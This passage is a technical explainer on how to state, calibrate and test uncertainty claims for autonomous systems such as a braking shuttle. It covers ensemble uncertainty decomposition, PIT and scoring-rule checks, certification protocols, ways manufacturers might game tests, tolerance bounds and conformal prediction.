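Raising *c*₁ makes every network less confident, which mainly changes the aleatoric part. Raising *c*₂ moves the networks' predictions further apart, which mainly changes the epistemic part. If two networks give contact probabilities of 60% and 90%, setting *c*₁ to 2 changes these to 55% and 75%, while setting *c*₂ to 2 changes them to 38% and 96%. JUCAL sets the two constants to the values that give the averaged prediction the best logarithmic score on held-out data.

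Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of language models fine-tuned for six text-classification tasks, with either all the training data or a tenth of it. Compared with the best existing adjustments, JUCAL reduced the logarithmic loss by up to 15% and shortened the list of candidate labels needed to include the right one with high confidence by up to 20%. On most of the data sets, five networks with JUCAL did better than fifty with the standard single-constant adjustment. As expected from theory, the epistemic estimate of the fifty-network ensembles fell on all six tasks with ten times as much training data, while the aleatoric estimate usually showed no systematic fall.

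These improvements in prediction do not validate the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for any single input, because the logarithmic score depends only on the averaged prediction. Two networks that both predict 50% would get the same score on any data as a pair that predicts 99% and 1%, since both pairs average 50%. JUCAL can infer a balance between the two parts only because it applies the same two constants to every input. Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that no method can adjust one part completely separately from the other.

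Another approach trains the two estimates on different information. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own parameters. It trains the epistemic estimate on the model's prediction errors and the aleatoric estimate on persistent ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also reports estimates that behave differently, but its aleatoric estimate followed human disagreement only in data sets that recorded it.

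An example in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) shows why repeated labels are needed. For each of many X-rays, a model gives a 50% probability that the patient needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half the patients clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, and the model can't distinguish the two groups. With one doctor's label per scan, the labels are half yes and half no in both cases, so no analysis can separate the cases. With two independent labels per scan, the labels conflict on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

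Ahdritz and colleagues use this to derive a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the distribution of the data. If the model's predicted mixtures match those observed in repeated labels, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average over all the inputs that receive the same prediction. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of many labels per input, but two are enough if the uncertainty is measured as a variance. The method can't be used when an outcome can happen only once, as with a patient's recovery.

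### What survives in a claim

Unlike doctors, manufacturers of autonomous systems can often repeat a test. Suppose the maker of a language-model agent runs it twice on each of many tasks. Overall, 10% of runs fail, and both runs fail on 4% of tasks. If every task had the same failure rate, both runs would fail on only 1% of tasks. The total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and differences between tasks account for 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 of it. So a third of the variance comes from ignorance about which tasks are hard, which a better forecast could remove, and two thirds is variation from run to run. The calculation needs no information from inside the model, but it treats the two runs as independent, so the tester has to reset the agent's memory between them.

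The standard error of the shuttle's mean gap is equally easy to defend. It requires independent stops made under the stated conditions, and a certifier can test it by asking a second team to make another 25 stops. The two averages should be within about 0.55 m of each other 95% of the time. With 100 stops instead of 25, the standard error would fall to 0.1 m, and moving the mean gap two standard errors either way would give contact probabilities from 1.4% to 3.6%. This range also relies on the normal curve, but the manufacturer can drop that assumption by counting contacts directly, which requires more stops.

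There is no comparable way to check a network's own split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A second team could train the same ensemble on the same data with larger starting weights and get a different epistemic figure, and no single test stop would show which team was right. A certifier should not accept the split as evidence of how much is still unknown until the developer can validate it against repeated outcomes.

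The manufacturer can still use the network's uncertainty to control the vehicle. If the shuttle slows down whenever its networks disagree, the manufacturer can test it with and without this feature and report how many contacts it prevents and how many needless stops it causes. Those results describe what the shuttle does, so they hold whatever the disagreement measures. But if the manufacturer asks to skip the wet tests because its ensemble showed little epistemic uncertainty about wet roads, the certifier should refuse, because Young's eight networks showed almost none about a result that their data could not determine.

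## When is a stated distribution calibrated, and how can a certifier check?

A certifier cannot check how a network splits its own uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts, but every test stop is evidence for or against the distribution the manufacturer has stated. Calibration is easiest to check when the outcome is yes or no. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a program that looks for disease in eye scans. If the program is calibrated, then among the scans it gives an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten come from diseased eyes. A certifier could run the same check on a language-model agent that states its chance of finishing each task.

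The shuttle's claim is harder to check because a stopping gap can take any value. The wet-road curve gives a probability for every distance, and the certifier has to test all of them at once with a few hundred stops.

### From gaps to numbers between 0 and 1

The usual tool is the probability integral transform (PIT). For each stop, the certifier looks up the stated probability of a gap that small or smaller:

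*u* = *F*(*y* | *x*)

Under the wet-road curve, a gap of 3.0 m has a *u* of 0.84 and a gap of 0.7 m has a *u* of 0.10. If the curve is right, 10% of gaps fall below its 10% quantile, and these are the gaps with a *u* below 0.1. The same holds for every percentage, so the values of *u* should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The transform puts wet and dry stops on one scale even though their curves differ.

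A histogram of the values also shows how a stated distribution is miscalibrated. The distribution is too narrow if the histogram is high at both ends, too wide if it has a hump in the middle, and biased in one direction if it slopes (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021, *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*).

The formula needs a small change if the distribution gives one exact value a nonzero probability. Suppose the manufacturer adds a 0.5% chance that the shuttle never brakes, recorded as −5 m. Giving every such run the same *u* would put a spike in the histogram, so the certifier gives each one a random value between 0 and 0.005.

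Statisticians often measure unevenness with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the share of values below *u* and *u* itself. With 400 stops, it exceeds 0.068 by chance alone about 5% of the time. This test is weak in the tails. If 7% of gaps fell below the stated 5% quantile, the difference there would be only 0.02, so the certifier needs a separate check of the tail.

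Real errors often have heavy tails. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) added predictive distributions to a network that locates points in camera images, including points on the runway in an aircraft landing application. They adjusted the distributions on held-out data representing the intended operating conditions. On a standard set of photographs, a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, matched the errors best. They also provide a normal version, because much of the software that would use the estimates is designed for one.

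### Calibrated over the year, wrong in the rain

Suppose the manufacturer states the half-wet mixture as a single curve for all stops, and half the shuttle's stops over a year are wet. Over the whole year, the PIT values are spread evenly and the stated 1.1% chance of contact is correct. On wet roads, however, the true chance is 2.3%, about twice the stated one, and 91% of wet stops fall below the mixture's median of 3.33 m.

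This curve is calibrated in one sense and badly wrong in another, so anyone claiming calibration has to specify which sense they mean. The three main kinds of calibration are listed below, where *U* is the PIT value of a future run and *X* is its operating condition.

| Kind of calibration | Requirement, for every *u* from 0 to 1 | Does the pooled curve meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(*U* ≤ *u*) = *u* over the whole condition mix | Yes, if half the stops are wet |
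| Group-wise | P(*U* ≤ *u* \| *X* in *g*) = *u* for each listed group *g* | No, if the groups are wet and dry |
| Conditional | P(*U* ≤ *u* \| *X* = *x*) = *u* for every condition *x* | No |

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call the first kind "probabilistic calibration" and reserve "marginal" for agreement between the average stated curve and the long-run distribution of outcomes. Conformal prediction, a method for building intervals, normally guarantees only marginal coverage.

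*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) gives an example of a model that is marginally calibrated but uninformative. The input *x* is a whole number from 1 to 5, with 3 the most common and 1 and 5 rare. The outcome is normal with mean *x* − 3 and variance 1. The model ignores *x* and always predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Averaged over all inputs, the model is almost perfectly calibrated. But when *x* is 1, about 37% of outcomes fall below its 5% quantile, and when *x* is 3, only 1% do.

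A forecaster can pass the PIT check while getting every forecast wrong. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes that varied around a changing average. One forecaster, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, knew the current average, but each forecast had one of three errors, chosen at random: it was half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or had a standard deviation 30% too large. These errors cancel almost completely, so the PIT values depart from evenness by at most 0.0032. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need around 180,000 outcomes to have a fair chance of detecting that departure.

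Conditional calibration would rule out all these cases, but it depends on what *x* includes. The shuttle's separate wet-road curve is calibrated for wet stops as a group but not for each friction reading, because contact rises to 25% on the slipperiest roads. Valentin argues in the thesis that nobody can demand calibration for every *x*, since *x* might be unobservable or might already reveal the outcome. Valentin therefore asks for calibration on features that people can name, such as the time of day. Group-wise calibration is thus the practical standard for a certifier, and the choice of groups matters as much as the test.

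### Sharpness, and scores that reward honesty

Sharpness is how narrow a predictive distribution is. It depends only on the forecast, while calibration depends on both the forecast and the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

A certifier who checks only marginal calibration can miss a large improvement in sharpness. In *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) estimated an aircraft's position from the corners of a runway in simulated approaches. Combining successive estimates with a Kalman filter, which weights each new measurement by its uncertainty, improved sharpness by 50% while preserving marginal calibration.

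A proper scoring rule measures calibration and sharpness together. It gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating their true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. If *S*(*P*, *Q*) is the average penalty for stating *P* when outcomes follow *Q*, the rule is proper if

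*S*(*Q*, *Q*) ≤ *S*(*P*, *Q*) for every *P* and *Q*

It is strictly proper if only *P* = *Q* gives the minimum. The Brier score is strictly proper for yes-or-no outcomes. For a number such as the stopping gap, two common choices are the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

logarithmic score = −ln *p*(*y*)

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

Here *p* is the stated density, and 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the outcome is at or below *x* and 0 otherwise. The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is one exact value. If the shuttle really follows its two separate curves and half the stops are wet, three claims would score as follows.

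| Claim | Central 90% interval | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Separate wet and dry curves | 3.3 m wide when wet, 1.6 m when dry | 0.42 m |
| Separate curves with doubled standard deviations | 6.6 m wide when wet, 3.3 m when dry | 0.49 m |
| One pooled curve | 3.9 m wide | 0.72 m |

The pooled curve scores worst, even though it is marginally calibrated and the other flawed claim, the doubled curves, is not. The doubled curves at least distinguish wet roads from dry ones.

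Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose the shuttle fails to brake in 1% of wet runs, and one claim includes this failure while another omits it. Including the failure improves the average CRPS only from 0.6229 m to 0.6223 m, a difference no realistic test could detect. The average logarithmic score improves from about 1.66 to 1.46 (if the claim spreads the 1% over a metre around −5 m). The certifier should choose the score before testing begins. The logarithmic score suits rare, severe failures better, but its penalty is infinite if even one outcome falls where the claim gave zero density.

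### A test protocol

These checks fit together into a procedure with five steps.

1. The manufacturer deposits the complete claim, including the curve for every operating condition and the software version, before testing starts.
2. The certifier chooses the test cases and keeps them secret until each run begins.
3. The certifier converts each outcome into a PIT value and checks that the values are evenly spread.
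4. Within each condition, the certifier counts how many outcomes fall on the wrong side of a stated bound.
5. The certifier compares the claim's average score with that of a simple baseline, such as one pooled curve.

The first step matters because a forecaster who may adjust each forecast after seeing earlier results can look calibrated without any knowledge. For example, a manufacturer could keep resetting its stated chance of contact to the contact rate so far. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) found that a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass many of the tests that rarely reject a correct forecast. Tests without this weakness exist, but they must use the forecaster's predictions for data not yet observed. Depositing all the curves at the start gives the certifier predictions for every condition, whether or not it is later tested.

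In the second step, the certifier has to spread the tests over sites as well as surfaces. If friction depends on the site, as in the earlier example, it accounts for 64% of the variance in wet gaps. A hundred wet stops at each of four sites would measure the mean gap only about as precisely as six independent stops. Ordinary tests of evenness would treat all 400 stops as independent and could reject a correct claim because of one slippery site.

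A certifier also needs a rule for missing outcomes. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, requires banks to state each day a loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days, known as value-at-risk. If a day's profit figure or value-at-risk is missing, the committee's *Internal models approach* counts that day as one on which the loss exceeded value-at-risk. This rule is stricter than the one in the certificate for language-model teams, which excludes unreadable results, and it removes any advantage in losing inconvenient data.

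### How many misses are too many?

The 5% quantile of the wet-road curve is about 0.4 m, so if the claim is correct, 400 independent wet stops should include, on average, 20 with gaps smaller than that. Suppose the certifier rejects the claim if there are 29 or more. The test's power, which is its chance of rejecting a false claim, depends on how wrong the claim is.

| True miss rate | Chance of rejection with 400 stops (limit 29) | Chance of rejection with 1,400 stops (limit 86) |
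|---|---|---|
| 5%, as claimed | 3% | 3% |
| 6% | 17% | 43% |
| 7% | 45% | 91% |
| 8% | 74% | over 99% |
| 10% | 98% | practically 100% |

With 400 stops, a shuttle that misses 7% of the time passes more often than it fails. If the extra misses come from a shorter average gap, the average is 1.83 m instead of 2 m, and the contact rate is 3.4% instead of 2.3%. Passing is therefore good evidence that the miss rate is below 10%, but weak evidence that it is 5%.

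The certifier can also compare the average gap over the same 400 stops with the stated 2 m. This test would catch this shuttle about 93% of the time, with the same 3% risk of rejecting a correct claim. The average gives more information because it depends on the size of every gap, whereas the count of misses is the same whether an ordinary gap was 1.5 m or 2.5 m. However, a problem confined to a few very short stops could easily have too little effect on the average to be detected, so the certifier needs both tests.

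The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* calculates how often a supervisor would make the wrong decision by rejecting any bank's model that has five or more misses in 250 trading days. A miss is a day when losses exceed the model's stated limit. An accurate model, with misses on 1% of days, would be rejected 10.8% of the time. A model with misses on 2% of days would pass 43.9% of the time, and one with misses on 3% of days would pass 12.8% of the time. Because no threshold keeps both kinds of error low, the Committee decided against using a single one.

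It divides the results into three zones instead. Up to four misses is green and carries no extra penalty. Five to nine is amber, where the bank has to hold more capital and the supervisor should encourage it to present more information about its model. Ten or more is red, and the supervisor raises the capital requirement further or may withdraw permission to use the model. A shuttle certifier could similarly accept a low count, reject a very high one, and order more stops when the count falls in between.

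### One verdict from many tests

A claim with many conditions produces many test results, and some will be bad by chance. Valentin proposes a way to combine the results into one decision, for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images.

The procedure begins with two tests on all the data. In the first, the model's central intervals for each probability *p* must contain the true value in at least a fraction 0.9*p* of cases, which allows a 10% margin. The second test uses the variance of the probability integral transform (PIT) values, which is 1/12 if they are evenly spread. A larger variance means that the distributions are too narrow, and the test again allows a 10% margin. Both tests are one-sided, because Valentin accepts distributions that are too wide when the system is safety-critical.

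The certifier then divides the data into groups by features such as time of day and repeats both tests in each group. To find out how large the groups must be, Valentin simulated a perfectly calibrated model and counted how often it failed the interval test.

| Outcomes per group | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rejections | 88% | 64% | 31% | 2% | 0% |

The thesis uses about 10,000 outcomes per group and assumes a false rejection rate of roughly 1%. (The table's 2% comes from only 100 simulated trials, so it is compatible with 1%.) The certifier then compares the number of failed tests with a binomial distribution, and rejects the model if a calibrated model would have less than a 0.1% chance of failing that many.

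Two tests on each of 20 groups make 40 tests. If a calibrated model fails each test 1% of the time, it will fail four or more about 0.07% of the time, so the certifier accepts up to three failures and rejects the model at four or more. If the rate is really 2%, the chance of wrongly rejecting a calibrated model rises to 0.8%. These figures also assume that the tests are independent, although the two tests in each group use the same data.

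The procedure gives a clear verdict with a stated basis, but it can accept a model that fails badly in one group. Valentin tests groups partly because distributions that are too narrow at dusk and dawn are dangerous. Yet a model whose distributions were far too narrow in a single dusk group, and fine elsewhere, would fail two tests out of 40 and be accepted. The certifier could prevent this by also limiting how miscalibrated any one group may be.

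The 10% margin is also loose where safety matters most. A 95% interval passes if it contains 85.5% of outcomes, so it can miss 14.5% of them instead of 5%. A 99% interval can miss 10.9% instead of 1%. Applying the margin to the miss rate would correct this, but a stricter limit in the tail would need more data. Collecting ten thousand outcomes per group may be feasible with camera images, but not with shuttle stops.

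*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin and others, 2025) evaluates the calibration and sharpness of a landing system's stated uncertainties. It also adapts an integrity check from satellite navigation to reject faulty outputs in flight.

### Checking results as they arrive

The error rates of an ordinary statistical test hold only if the certifier fixes the number of stops in advance. Ordering more stops because the first batch looked doubtful breaks this condition. A certifier who checks after every batch, and rejects the claim as soon as the result looks bad, will reject correct claims more often than the stated rate.

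A single check at the end can miss a bias that changes direction along the way. Arnold and colleagues imagine a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If the model's bias reverses halfway through, the opposite biases can cancel out, and the year's PIT values will look uniform. A shuttle that stops too close in winter and too far away in summer could pass an annual test for the same reason.

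Their solution uses e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true. The certifier calculates one for each new result, using a rule fixed before that result is known, and multiplies them together. If the claim is true, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. The certifier can therefore check after every stop and reject the claim as soon as the product reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim.

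This works like a bet against the manufacturer. Suppose the manufacturer claims a 5% miss rate and the certifier bets that the rate is 10%. Each miss doubles the product (0.10/0.05), and each stop without a miss multiplies it by about 0.947 (0.90/0.95). If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 1, so the certifier can't expect to gain. If the true rate is 10%, the product typically reaches 20 after about 145 stops.

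If the true rate is 7%, this bet slowly loses. A bet on 7% would win, but only after about 800 stops. The certifier doesn't know the true rate, but *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) describes how to estimate a rate to bet on from earlier results and update it as more come in. It also gives a higher threshold for delayed outcomes. If a claim is checked daily and each result takes ten days to arrive, the product would have to reach about 125 instead of 20.

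The running product also shows when a problem began. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) applies the method to economic forecasts and treats a sustained rise as useful evidence even before the product reaches the threshold. A certifier who kept testing the shuttle after approval could look up what changed in the week the rise started.

### How a manufacturer could pass without deserving to

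Banks have stated their own risk limits under supervision for years, and those limits have been both too high and too low. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian commercial banks. Losses should have exceeded the stated limits on about 74 days, but did so on two. *Strategic under reporting of bank risk* found that when banks had less equity, they exceeded their stated limits substantially more often in the following quarter. The penalties may affect which way a bank errs. According to a research digest from the CFA Institute (2018), banks in the green zone have an incentive to report conservatively to stay there, while those in the next zone have less to lose and tend more to under-report.

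A manufacturer that only wanted approval could also state very wide distributions. If it stated a standard deviation of 2 m instead of 1 m on wet roads, the shuttle would pass any one-sided coverage test, including Valentin's. Requiring a better score than a baseline limits this, but the doubled curves in the earlier example still beat the pooled one, so the certifier should also reject claims with far too few misses. Publishing the curves also helps, because a manufacturer that doubled the spread would have to publicly state a 16% chance of contact on wet roads. A deliberately cautious bound, like the satellite-navigation system's, is still acceptable if its maker presents it as a bound.

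A subtler way for a manufacturer to pass is to pool easy and hard conditions. On the pooled curve, the 5% quantile is 0.7 m, but 10% of wet stops fall below it, rather than 5%. The certifier can detect this by testing coverage within each condition, using groups it chooses after the manufacturer has deposited its claim. With 400 wet stops, the test would detect the discrepancy 98% of the time.

Each group also needs a strict enough limit. The Basel rules test every trading desk separately, but a desk fails on this measure only if it has more than 12 misses in a year at the 99% level, when a calibrated desk would average 2.5. According to the Basel Committee's table, a desk with three times the stated miss rate would pass 96% of the time.

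Calibration tests cannot detect operating conditions that are too narrow, because the claim may be true within them. A manufacturer could certify the shuttle only for dry roads, and its curve would be both sharp and calibrated. Rudner and Toner stress that good calibration carries no guarantee for data that differ meaningfully from the data behind the model, so this approval would provide no assurance in the rain. The certifier can require a minimum set of conditions for each kind of use and make the manufacturer publish the share of normal operation that the claim covers, which for a dry-only claim would be half at a site where half the runs are wet.

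The manufacturer might also use the boundaries of the stated conditions to excuse a contact, for example by arguing that the road had standing water. Before each run starts, the certifier should record whether it qualifies, and should count a qualifying run even if conditions worsen on the way.

A manufacturer can exploit the limited power of the tests by submitting the same software repeatedly. A shuttle with a true miss rate of 7% has a 55% chance of passing the 400-stop test. If the manufacturer gets three attempts and needs to pass only once, its chance rises to 91%. Using new test cases each time would not prevent this, because the manufacturer is relying on luck rather than knowledge of the cases.

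The certifier can prevent this by registering every submission and adding the results together. If the claim is correct, 1,200 stops would produce about 60 misses, and a limit of 75 would again wrongly reject the claim about 3% of the time. The shuttle with the 7% miss rate would have only a 14% chance of passing. A manufacturer could try to discard its earlier results by changing the version number, so the certifier should keep counting them unless the manufacturer shows that the braking behaviour has changed.

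## What can a finite number of tests guarantee?

The certifier's checks in the last section started from a curve the manufacturer had stated. The manufacturer has to get that curve from its own tests, and in the specimen claim it assumed that stopping gaps follow a normal distribution. It can prove a good deal without assuming any particular distribution, provided its test runs are independent and come from the same conditions as the future runs.

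### The shortest of 59 gaps

Let *q* be the true 5% quantile of the gap on wet roads, which the manufacturer doesn't know. Each wet stop has a 95% chance of leaving a gap longer than *q*, so the chance that 59 independent stops all do so is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. In the other 95.2% of test programmes, at least one gap is *q* or shorter, so at least 95% of future wet stops will leave a gap no shorter than the shortest one observed. This is a tolerance bound like the one for aircraft metal, but it doesn't assume a normal distribution.

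In general, the worst of *n* runs bounds a share *τ* of future runs, with error rate *δ*, if

*τ*ⁿ ≤ *δ*, which means *n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln *τ*

With 95% confidence, bounding 95% of runs takes 59 tests and bounding 99% takes 299. (Bounding all but one run in a billion would take about three billion.)

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) dates this kind of bound to 1945 and gives the rule for larger samples. With 300 gaps, for example, the manufacturer can use the ninth-shortest instead of the shortest, because the chance that fewer than nine of them are *q* or shorter is below 5%. If the gaps have a true mean of 2 m and a true standard deviation of 1 m, the bounds would typically be as follows.

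| Wet stops | Gap that serves as the bound | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Shortest | −0.3 m |
| 300 | 9th-shortest | 0.1 m |
| 1,000 | 39th-shortest | 0.2 m |
| Unlimited | True 5% quantile | 0.4 m |

The bound from 59 stops is valid but nearly useless to a site owner, because it typically lies beyond the point of contact. With 300 stops, dropping the normal distribution lowers the bound by only about 10 cm from the 0.2 m that the normal calculation gave. The difference is larger further into the tail. For 99% of stops, the normal calculation gave −0.5 m, while the shortest of 300 gaps is typically about −0.8 m.

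The manufacturer can bound the contact rate in a similar way. If seven of the 300 wet stops end in contact, it finds the highest contact rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seven or fewer contacts. That rate is 4.3%, so the manufacturer can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher.

As in the certifier's own tests, stops at one site aren't independent evidence about other sites if friction depends on the site. To support a claim about new sites, the manufacturer could draw 59 sites at random from those it plans to serve and make one stop at each.

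### A band around the whole curve

A tolerance bound fixes one point of the distribution. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every point at once. The manufacturer plots, for each distance, the share of its test gaps at or below that distance. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, this observed curve is nowhere further from the true one than

*ε* = √( ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*) )

At 95% confidence, *ε* is 7.8 percentage points for 300 runs and 4.3 points for 1,000. Reducing it to one point would take about 18,400 runs. The result is a probability box that assumes no particular shape for the distribution. Because the band holds at all thresholds simultaneously, one site owner can look up the chance of contact and another the chance of a gap over 4.5 m, and both can choose their thresholds after seeing the data.

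Like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the band is weak in the tails. With seven contacts in 300 stops, it puts the contact rate between 0% and 10%, although the direct count already rules out rates above 4.3%.

Averages are even harder to guarantee. Vincent and colleagues point out that no finite number of tests can bound an average cost from above unless something else limits the worst possible cost, because a loss rare enough to be missing from the tests could be large enough to dominate the average. The shuttle's claim has such a limit, since it records the worst outcome as −5 m. Their method replaces the longest 7% of the 300 gaps with −5 m and averages the result. This typically proves only that the mean gap exceeds 1.4 m, whereas the normal model put it above 1.8 m.

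### Robots in simulation

Vincent and colleagues apply these bounds to robots by reducing each complete run to one number, its cost. The simulator then works as a random-number generator, so the number of runs needed doesn't depend on how complicated the robot is.

The bounds were tested on three simulated walking and swimming robots, using 100 runs at a time. For example, the 75th-lowest cost in 100 runs is a bound that at least 70% of new runs should stay below, with 80% confidence. Each calculation was repeated 1,000 times, and the bounds were compared with true values estimated from 10,000 runs. The bounds held at least 80% of the time. Those on quantiles and failure rates were tight, while those on averages were fairly loose. An 80% confidence level is low for a safety claim, but the same formulas work at 95%.

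A manufacturer can spoil such a guarantee by testing several designs and publishing the best result. In another experiment, a simulated robot hand had to turn over an egg of uncertain weight and friction. Vincent and colleagues ran 20 candidate plans 30 times each and picked the plan with the lowest bound. Without a correction, the chosen plan's bound failed more than the permitted 20% of the time, because a lucky set of runs can give a plan the lowest bound. If all 20 plans were equally good, the chosen plan's bound might hold only 1.2% of the time (0.8^20). Calculating each plan's bound with an error rate of 1.1% instead of 20% corrects for this.

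The correction is practical for the shuttle. A manufacturer choosing among ten brake settings would need 103 wet stops with each setting instead of 59. It could also choose a setting by any method and then make 59 new stops with that setting alone.

### Predicting the next stop from 99 earlier ones

A single limit for all wet roads does not use information available before a particular run, such as the shuttle's friction reading. Conformal prediction turns any predictor, including one that uses this information, into a bound for the next case. In the split version, which keeps training and calibration data separate, the manufacturer would proceed as follows.

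1. It trains a model to predict the gap from the friction reading, then freezes the model.
2. It makes 99 new stops and records each shortfall, meaning the predicted gap minus the actual gap.
3. It sorts the 99 shortfalls and takes the 95th smallest, *s*.
4. Before the next run, it predicts a gap *g* and states that the actual gap will be at least *g* − *s*.

With *n* calibration runs and a permitted miss rate *α*, the manufacturer ranks the shortfalls from smallest to largest and sets *s* to the one whose rank is (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. The stated limit is the model's prediction minus *s*, so if *s* is 1.0 m and the model predicts 2.6 m, the limit is 1.6 m.

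The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the 99 calibration runs and the next run could come in any order without changing their joint probability. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy it. If all 100 shortfalls are sorted from smallest to largest, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It is no larger than *s* exactly when it takes one of the first 95, so the limit holds with a probability of 95%. Ties can only raise this probability. The limits are valid even if the model is bad, but a bad model has large shortfalls, which make its limits too cautious to be of much use.

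### What the 95% refers to

Conformal prediction and tolerance bounds can both use the worst test run as a limit, but they give different guarantees. With conformal prediction, 19 runs are enough for a 95% chance that the next run will be no worse than the limit, because a twentieth run has only a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst of all. A tolerance bound takes 59 runs because it gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs will be no worse than the limit.

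| Promise about the worst run | 90% of runs | 95% of runs | 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds on average over calibration sets | 9 tests | 19 tests | 99 tests |
| Holds for this calibration set, with 95% confidence | 29 tests | 59 tests | 299 tests |

The 95% in the conformal guarantee is an average over the sets of calibration runs the manufacturer might have drawn. Some sets happen to contain only easy runs and give too optimistic a limit. With 19 runs, 38% of possible sets give a limit that fewer than 95% of future runs will meet.

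In their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain that, for continuous outcomes, true coverage varies between calibration sets, following a beta distribution centred near the target. With the shuttle's 99 stops, coverage averages 95%, but there is a 44% chance that it is below 95% and a 2.5% chance that it is below 90%. A certifier approves one product with one calibration set, so the stronger promise is appropriate, namely that coverage with that set is very likely to be at least 95%. The manufacturer can make this promise with the same 99 stops by using the 98th-smallest shortfall instead of the 95th.

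Lindemann and colleagues give a simple correction based on Hoeffding's inequality that would require about 600 runs for this guarantee, whereas the exact binomial calculation requires 59.

The 95% is also marginal, like the calibration of the pooled curve for wet and dry roads, and more calibration runs don't change that. If 4% of runs are in fog, the limit could fail in all of them and still hold in 95% of runs overall, as long as it holds in 99% of the rest.

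### From one limit to a whole distribution

The same 99 stops can produce a full predictive distribution. The manufacturer takes each calibration stop's error (actual gap minus predicted gap) and adds it to the new prediction, which gives 99 candidate gaps. Allen, Pescara and Ziegel (2026), in *Residual distribution predictive systems*, study two curves built from such candidates:

lower curve at *y* = (number of candidates below *y*) / 100

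upper curve at *y* = (number of candidates at or below *y*, plus 1) / 100

If four of the 99 candidates are below zero and none is exactly zero, the stated chance of contact is between 4% and 5%. Under exchangeability, the region between the curves is certain to contain a marginally calibrated distribution.

Allen and colleagues suggest that a wide region indicates large epistemic uncertainty, but in the split version the curves are always 1/(n + 1) apart, where n is the number of calibration runs. With 99 calibration stops, the gap is one percentage point in both drizzle and ice, even if no calibration stop was on ice. The gap also doesn't account for chance variation in which stops ended up in the calibration set. The DKW band for the distribution of errors, based on the same 99 stops, extends 13.6 points either way. A certifier who took "4% to 5%" as the range of possible contact rates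 would therefore greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

The full version of the method refits the model for every value the next outcome might take, and the distance between its curves can vary. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a flexible model gave a narrower distribution than a straight line but a larger distance between the curves, because the flexible model was harder to estimate. This distance is closer to a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but the refitting is often too slow to be practical.

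### Checking a learned controller

The moments within one run depend on each other, so they aren't exchangeable. Engineers therefore usually treat the complete run as one data point. Lindemann and colleagues did so for a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. For 228 time steps, the pole had to tilt by no more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and the cart had to stay within 4.5 units of its starting area. They scored each run by its smallest margin from either limit.

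At a 95% level, the average bound on that margin was 0.113, so the pole should stay within about 5 degrees of upright in 95% of runs. The experiment was repeated 500 times for each calibration size. On average, the bound held for 95.0% of new runs with 100 calibration runs, 95.6% with 300 and 95.2% with 500. Using more calibration runs hardly changed these averages, as the theory predicts, but it reduces the variation from one calibration set to another.

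Bounding each time step separately would require many more calibration runs. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that the permitted error must then be divided among the steps. For 228 steps, each would get 0.05/228, and the smallest usable calibration set would grow from 19 runs to 4,559.

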